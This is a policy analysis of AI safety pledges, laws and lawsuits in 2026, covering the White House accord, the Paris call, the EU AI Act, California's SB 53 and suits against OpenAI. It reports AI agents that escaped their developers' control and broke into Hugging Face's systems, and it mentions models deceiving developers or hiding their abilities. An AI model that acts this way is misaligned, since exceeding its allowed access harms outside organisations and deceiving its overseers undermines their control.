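The kind of work the companies stopped provides some evidence about their motives. They mostly stopped tests and training in which an agent might reach somebody else's computers, and resumed once they had strengthened the barriers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments. OpenAI went further and held back its largest run until it had more evidence that its models would behave well. Neither company stopped making its models more capable in general. A developer mainly worried about lawsuits, customers or regulators would have behaved this way, but so would a conscientious engineer who had found the fault.

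Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, likewise had fewer accidents at their own plants but didn't cut pollution. The 2026 break-ins were closer to accidents than to pollution, because the developer suffered much of the damage. The pauses therefore weaken premise 1 for harms that also hurt the developer, but they are poor evidence that a developer would pause to prevent harm if it didn't expect to suffer itself.

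The companies may also have changed their estimate of the risk more than their priorities. After July, for example, OpenAI could no longer assume that its test environments were secure. In the hypothetical race, a higher estimate of the risk alone can move a developer from Fast to Safe.

### Offers to slow down together

On September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow down how quickly they make models more capable. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he gave two main reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and agents had behaved in ways their developers didn't intend, as happened in July.

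Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Third, governments would extend that coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

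OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed the same day that developers need to slow the pace, and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which does not commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology.

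The offer of embedded evaluators means more than the remarks about a pause that Hassabis and Amodei made in January, because the company would give up some secrecy and the evaluators could later tell rivals or governments whether it had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would each like to stop will do so only if each can quickly see the other stop, so such reports could matter a great deal. However, Amodei described the evaluators' role as verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, which doesn't include halting a training run.

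Such access let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, find several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in 2026. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

Some critics distrusted the offer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing its stock market listing, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The leading company loses least from an industry-wide slowdown because its rivals can't catch up during it. David Sacks, a technology investor, also questioned Amodei's motives.

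Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the proposal itself. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security. If he is right that companies will hold back dangerous models on their own, premise 2 is mostly wrong. But a company that delays one release because the model isn't ready gives up much less than one that stops while a rival overtakes it.

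Governments were no more receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Competition law was another obstacle. Amodei wanted an exemption so developers could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for one before introducing the evaluators. By late October, plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Legal threats may therefore push individual companies towards safety but discourage them from acting together.

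### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes four layers of control that each company agreed to have:

- **Internal controls** that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
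- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor** that assesses the controls as well.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump described the approach as self-policing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the White House's move towards industry self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

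Two months later, the signatories accepted some deadlines. On December 3, they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA (2026). Each company also has to announce by that date how it will introduce the internal controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

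An outsider can easily check whether a company has met most of these dates, such as having an auditor on January 1, but can't so easily tell whether the auditor is any good. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Responsible Care's outside auditors checked only management systems and made no measurable difference. Auditors under the accord would do better if they tried to defeat the controls themselves, as METR did at Anthropic, but Crowell & Moring's account of the accord includes no such requirement.

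### The Paris call

In November, governments and companies endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration led by France. BetaKit lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also names Microsoft and lists Japan among the first governments to endorse. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the declaration remains open to them.

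The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents, and shut systems down when something goes wrong, to contain the damage. The signatories also agreed to work on common technical standards and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people could compare models. The collection could help with the vague wording that SaferAI found in companies' safety frameworks.

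Of the new pledges, the promise to shut systems down is closest to the one Anthropic gave up in February. But Anthropic had promised to stop before a model became too dangerous, while under the Paris call a company stops after something has gone wrong, when it usually has its own reasons to do so.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content of the declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

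### How the new pledges compare with those of 2023

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 | 10 at first |
| Precision | Eight broad promises | Four layers of control, most with dates, but no safety level that a model has to meet | Broad promises on testing, warnings and shutdown |
| Verification | None arranged | An auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | Some independent testing |
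| Sanction | None | None | None |

The accord is the most precise of the three about what a company must set up. It applies to both training and use, whereas the 2023 commitments covered only future models more powerful than those then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Both new pledges improve on the verification in the 2023 commitments, under which outsiders mostly had to take companies at their word. Auditors later found published evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised in 2023.

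None of the three includes a sanction, but the 2023 commitments came with a stronger threat of one. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House (2023) again presented the commitments as interim steps while it worked on regulation. A company could therefore expect that breaking them would make strict rules more likely. In 2026 the White House offered self-policing as the policy itself, so a company has less to fear from the federal government if it misses a deadline.

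Some major developers also did not sign both of the new pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI did. Google and Meta signed only the accord, so they did not make the Paris call's promises to give early warnings and shut systems down. Microsoft signed only the Paris call, and none of the accord's six signatories is Chinese. If premise 2 is right, these gaps matter more than the pledges' wording, because the careful companies still have to compete with those that promised less.

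## AI safety laws and their enforcement so far

Laws also bind developers that refuse to sign pledges. Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but it still has to obey the AI Act, which the code helps companies follow. California's rules for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

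### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how it built the model, inform the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the rules took effect.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can dispute this. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

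These duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up the code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the Commission a report on each model's risks before release. The developer also agrees to report incidents within set deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

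Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that sign can show that they obey the Act by following the code, while those that don't have to prove it some other way and can expect more questions. This is stricter than the scheme Han and colleagues modelled, in which developers who refused to promise could work as they liked.

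For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun with requests for information, which are a mild first step, but it can fine a company for false answers, and the answers may show whether the company follows its own safety framework.

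Large fines are unlikely soon. The Commission opened a formal case against X, Elon Musk's social network, under another EU law in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million.

The Act's "high-risk" duties apply to particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply until technical standards were ready. The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models. It does support premise 4, that change on this scale is too rare or too slow, since by December 2027 more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the Act.

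### The American state laws

California moved faster. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that year after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. No disaster had prompted the law, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, less than two years after Wiener introduced the first bill.

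The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The maximum penalty had earlier been $10 million, and lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

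The final law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which also have revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. For each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

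"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or similar crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
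|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations (a presumption) | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for most duties | Similar to California's |
| Main duties | Test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model | Much the same as California's |
| Reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
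| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's law also became milder before it was final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

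Illinois's audits could fill the largest gap in the California law, which mostly relies on what developers report about themselves. Wiener has predicted that audits may return in California under its next governor. Whether audits help will depend on whether the auditors test the models or, as in the chemical industry, only check management systems.

SB 53 also relies on employees for information. A developer can't punish employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and it must give them an anonymous way to report internally. They can sue if the developer retaliates. Only the Attorney General can sue over the rest of the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

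Other outsiders learn much less, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and developers can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. Developers must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could still compare them with the published ones.

### What a breach costs

Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU maximum of 3% would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

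A company's revenue indicates how easily it could pay a fine, but not whether the fine would deter it. To deter a breach, the expected penalty has to exceed what the company gains from it, and that gain may be far smaller than the company's revenue.

Suppose a developer could save $100,000 in staff time by publishing a required report late. If there is a one in four chance that the state proves the breach and imposes the full $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $250,000, so publishing on time is cheaper. But suppose that skipping a promised safety test lets the developer release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $50 million in profit. The expected penalty is still $250,000, or 0.5% of the gain. Even if the state were certain to detect the breach, it would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to make the breach unprofitable.

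SB 53 is therefore strong enough to make a company that cares only about money publish documents, but far too weak to make it delay a valuable release. Companies were already publishing many of these documents voluntarily.

With the maximum EU fine, the same early release would be unprofitable if the Commission had more than a 2.6% chance of proving the breach. But the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum. In April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of Apple's turnover, under a competition law that allows fines of up to 10%. At that rate, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would be fined about $98 million. With a one in four chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be about $24 million, less than half the gain from releasing early.

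The Commission's power to take a model off the market may deter companies more than its fines do. If this developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a month without European sales would cost it $1.1 billion. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 mostly leaves the safety standard to the developer. Each developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including defining dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and using outside assessors. The law doesn't set the danger level or specify which safeguards are good enough. But once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

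This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which none of the White House pledges did. It also rewards companies for promising less. Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model until its filters block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, then releases it when they block 97%. If the state has the test results, it might have an 80% chance of proving a breach. If a second developer releases an identical model after promising only "appropriate" safeguards, the chance might be 10%. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the first developer's expected penalty would be $800,000 and the second's $100,000.

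A saving of $700,000 is less than six minutes of revenue for the largest developers, so the fine itself gives them little reason to be vague. Avoiding bad publicity and evidence for other lawsuits probably matters more. But if California raised its maximum fine to 3% of turnover and changed nothing else, the saving from a vague promise would grow to about $1.4 billion. A much larger fine would deter companies from breaking precise promises, but it would also give them a strong reason not to make such promises. The EU avoids some of this problem because the Act itself requires companies to reduce serious risks, so a company can't shrink that duty by writing a weaker framework.

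A developer in California can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public might therefore learn of a weaker promise only after the affected model is on sale. Requiring a justification is still an improvement on the unexplained revisions that SaferAI complained about.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements could make companies say less about catastrophic risk, because anything they say might later count against them. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and large developers must still summarise their risk assessments for each new model. But an executive who would otherwise speak openly in an interview has little reason to risk a court finding their statements unreasonable.

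### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI denied violating the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

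OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified the intended meaning. OpenAI's tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. However, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and used substitute tests.

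The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already ranked first in public tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The case depends on what the framework required and whether the model had the ability that would trigger the requirement, both of which are disputed. OpenAI wrote the framework and ran the tests, so it had a large advantage on both points, though a court might still reject its interpretation. The good-faith exemption applies only to misleading statements, so sincerely misreading its own framework wouldn't necessarily excuse OpenAI for failing to follow it.

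The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) names the same two claims.

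The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents get into other organisations' systems. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes, so the state could in principle rely on SB 53 within this claim. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers the community, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

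According to the complaint, OpenAI removes some safeguards from its experimental models, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports rather than confirmed cyberattacks.

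Bonta may prefer older laws because of how SB 53 is worded. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, and the break-in fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law's reporting rule may therefore not have covered the break-in, the best-known loss of control so far.

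The older laws also offer stronger remedies. California is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI operates, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities, so each violation could cost them $5,000 together. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000.

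Courts can count violations in other ways, though. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, charging $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications. If a court counted each of OpenAI's statements to users as a violation, the older law could cost the company far more than SB 53. But the state would have to prove that those statements were misleading.

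OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

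Even if the suit's allegations are true, OpenAI's objection matters for premise 2, that a developer acting alone loses ground to its rivals. A court order that makes only OpenAI test more slowly would give its competitors an advantage. But those competitors might tighten their own testing to avoid being sued next, so the suit could have a wider effect than the order.

Bonta sued quickly, about four months after the break-in, but the case may take much longer to resolve. Californian counties and cities brought a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the paint companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. A court can order temporary measures sooner if the state persuades it that the danger is urgent.

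California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By November, the state was complaining that OpenAI had supplied mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If the complaint is accurate, even a state with legal power to demand documents can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer's tests.

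### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the break-in. The case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including addiction among children. The Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court for an injunction against practices it considers dangerous and an order to end what it calls a public nuisance. It blames the harm on OpenAI's wish to win the AI "arms race", so premise 2 is part of the accusation. Florida also wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

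At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, the Associated Press reports. These suits mostly concern harms to identifiable users, which ordinary consumer protection law handles fairly well. The suits may lead to better protection for teenagers without changing how a developer deals with the risk of a catastrophe. But suing Altman personally could have a wider effect, because an executive may fear personal liability much more than a fine the company can easily pay.

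On November 12, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and have no reliable way to control their models. They want a court order rather than money.

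An order against all five would fit premise 3 better than one against OpenAI alone, because obeying it would not give any leading American company an advantage over the others. But this suit is harder to win than California's, because private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that the company's conduct cost them money or property, and a judge may not want to set safety policy for a whole industry.

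The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's stock market filing, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That weakens the hope that insurers will make developers careful, because an insurer that will pay only a small part of a possible loss has no reason to charge developers for the risk of the rest.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

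The FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices, even though no federal statute requires those practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it seeks an order, often by agreement, and can then fine the company more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Such an order could last 20 years and include regular outside assessments, so it could bind a developer to a safety programme without a new law from Congress.

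### Federal policy

An executive order of June 2026 covers the government's access to frontier models before their release. Critics say it amounts to licensing. A licensing system would stop a company from releasing a model until the government agreed, whereas access only lets the government see the model first. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't by itself create fines for private companies.

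The critics still have a point, because a company may find it hard to ignore a government that has examined its model and objects to the release, especially if the company wants government contracts. American drug law shows that a regulator can block a product even when the law doesn't require its approval. Under the 1938 act, a manufacturer could sell a new drug after a waiting period unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, which was enough for Frances Kelsey to block thalidomide. Supporters of safety testing could therefore welcome the pressure that critics dislike, though a published standard would better protect companies from political favouritism.

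Bills that would make review compulsory have stalled in Congress. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for a release that broke this rule. Violations would almost certainly be detected, because model releases are public. But two weeks of the minimum fine would total $14 million, less than the $50 million gain in the invented example.

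The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state and local AI rules, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

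Bonta says he opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. Wiener told a conference in February that it was "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing too, but he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

The case for a single national rule is reasonable. Fifty different state laws could add a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer, and SB 53 itself overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk within California. Premise 3 also supports a rule that covers as many competitors as possible. The danger is that Congress could remove the state laws before replacing them. In the meantime, New York has reduced the paperwork problem by keeping its law close to California's.

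The dispute may also partly explain Bonta's choice of laws. Attempts to override state regulation have mainly targeted laws about AI, and the proposed ten-year ban exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so the federal government would probably find nuisance and unfair competition law harder to displace than SB 53.

### Objections to the laws

Opponents of AI safety laws often warn that big companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, for example through expensive safety duties that keep small rivals out of the market. OpenAI gave this suspicion some support in August 2026, when it called for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at regulation in 2024. By August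 2026 it was already paying for much more monitoring itself, and a legal requirement would make its competitors pay for monitoring too.

A proposal can be good even if the companies supporting it stand to gain. A careful company that fears losing ground to rivals would ask for the same rule as a cynical one, and DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was useful even if it expected to profit from the substitutes. The design of a rule is better evidence of its merit than the motives of its supporters. SB 53, for example, reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

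There is more evidence of capture through weakened rules. SB 1047 failed after the industry objected, and legislators removed independent audits and most of the maximum penalty from its successor before passing it. Some of those changes may have been sensible compromises, but the law lets each company write its own standard, which is convenient for the companies.

Others object that AI changes too fast for legislation. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and European lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared. A fixed threshold for computing power can also become too broad or too narrow. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models would exceed California's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better methods could let a developer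 build a dangerous model below the threshold.

One option is to put the details somewhere easier to change than the law itself. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the code of practice can change separately from the law. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. Company frameworks are the most flexible part of the law, since a developer can update its framework whenever it learns something, but it can also weaken the framework this way.

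The July break-in supports the objection that specific rules age quickly. SB 53 was less than seven months old, but its reporting rule may not have covered the break-in, which almost everyone considered serious. General laws on nuisance and deception, which are far older than modern AI, still gave the state a way to act. A state with both kinds of law is therefore less exposed when specific rules become outdated.

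Developers couldn't avoid most of these rules by moving their offices, which weakens the last common objection, that they will leave. The AI Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to Mondaq, SB 53 isn't limited to developers based in California and will probably apply to companies that sell there. To avoid these laws, a company would have to give up customers in those markets, much as tanker owners who rejected double hulls would eventually have lost access to American ports.

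Companies can hold back products instead. In 2024, Meta said it would not release an advanced version of its Llama model in the EU because of uncertainty about European regulation. Consumers there lose a useful product, but they may still be affected if someone elsewhere uses the model for a cyberattack. Rules tied to sales are also weaker against risks that arise before a model is on the market. The experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done the same damage from a laboratory in a country with no AI law.

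AI companies have not left California in large numbers so far. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, with half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence about how companies would respond to stricter laws, because SB 53 costs a large developer very little. The same money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives California a reason to be lenient with the companies, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI.

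## Whether AI developers and states could change together

A Californian court can order OpenAI to test its models more carefully, but not a developer in Beijing. Whole industries have changed quickly when few firms had to change, outsiders could easily check their compliance, and someone powerful had a proposal ready, as in the phase-out of CFCs. Frontier AI meets the first condition better than the other two.

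### How few developers would have to agree

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) expects an American regulator for frontier developers to have "perhaps, a dozen" members. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars in computing power, which keeps the number low.

However, a developer can publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error are wide, and Kimi's true score could be anywhere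 from 148 to 159.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. *How far behind are open models* argues that the general gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the main indices test models in simple standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

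The lag limits how much the leaders can hold back AI development by themselves. If they all stopped for a year while the other developers, starting four months behind, kept their pace, the others would catch up after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. They might slow down, though, because some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of better ones, and those who depend on this would eventually have nothing new to copy. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of this kind, according to the programmer Willison.

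A lag of a few months between closed and open models could still be useful. AISI, the UK institute, says defenders can use this time to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Once an open model is published, nobody can recall it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used one against OpenAI's agents in July. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this argument overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way criminal gangs can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

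An agreement that covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could miss these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but SB 53 gives California no equivalent power.

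### What outsiders can check

| What an agreement might limit | How outsiders could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales records, counts at data centres | Smuggled and rented chips |
| Size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | These show capacity, not what the chips are doing |
| Size of a training run | Chip logs, monitoring devices, repeating part of the run | Rivals have little experience of using these on each other |
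| Tests and controls inside a company | Embedded evaluators, audits, whistleblowers | Evaluators need the company's consent or a law |
| New research ideas | Interviews, whistleblowers | Ideas leave little physical trace |

Chips are the easiest part to count, since a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. But in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That wide range is a sign of how poor the records are. Companies can also rent chips in another country, so counting the chips each company owns isn't enough.

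It is harder to know what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a full record of the run. An inspector could then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training and check whether the result matched the fingerprint.

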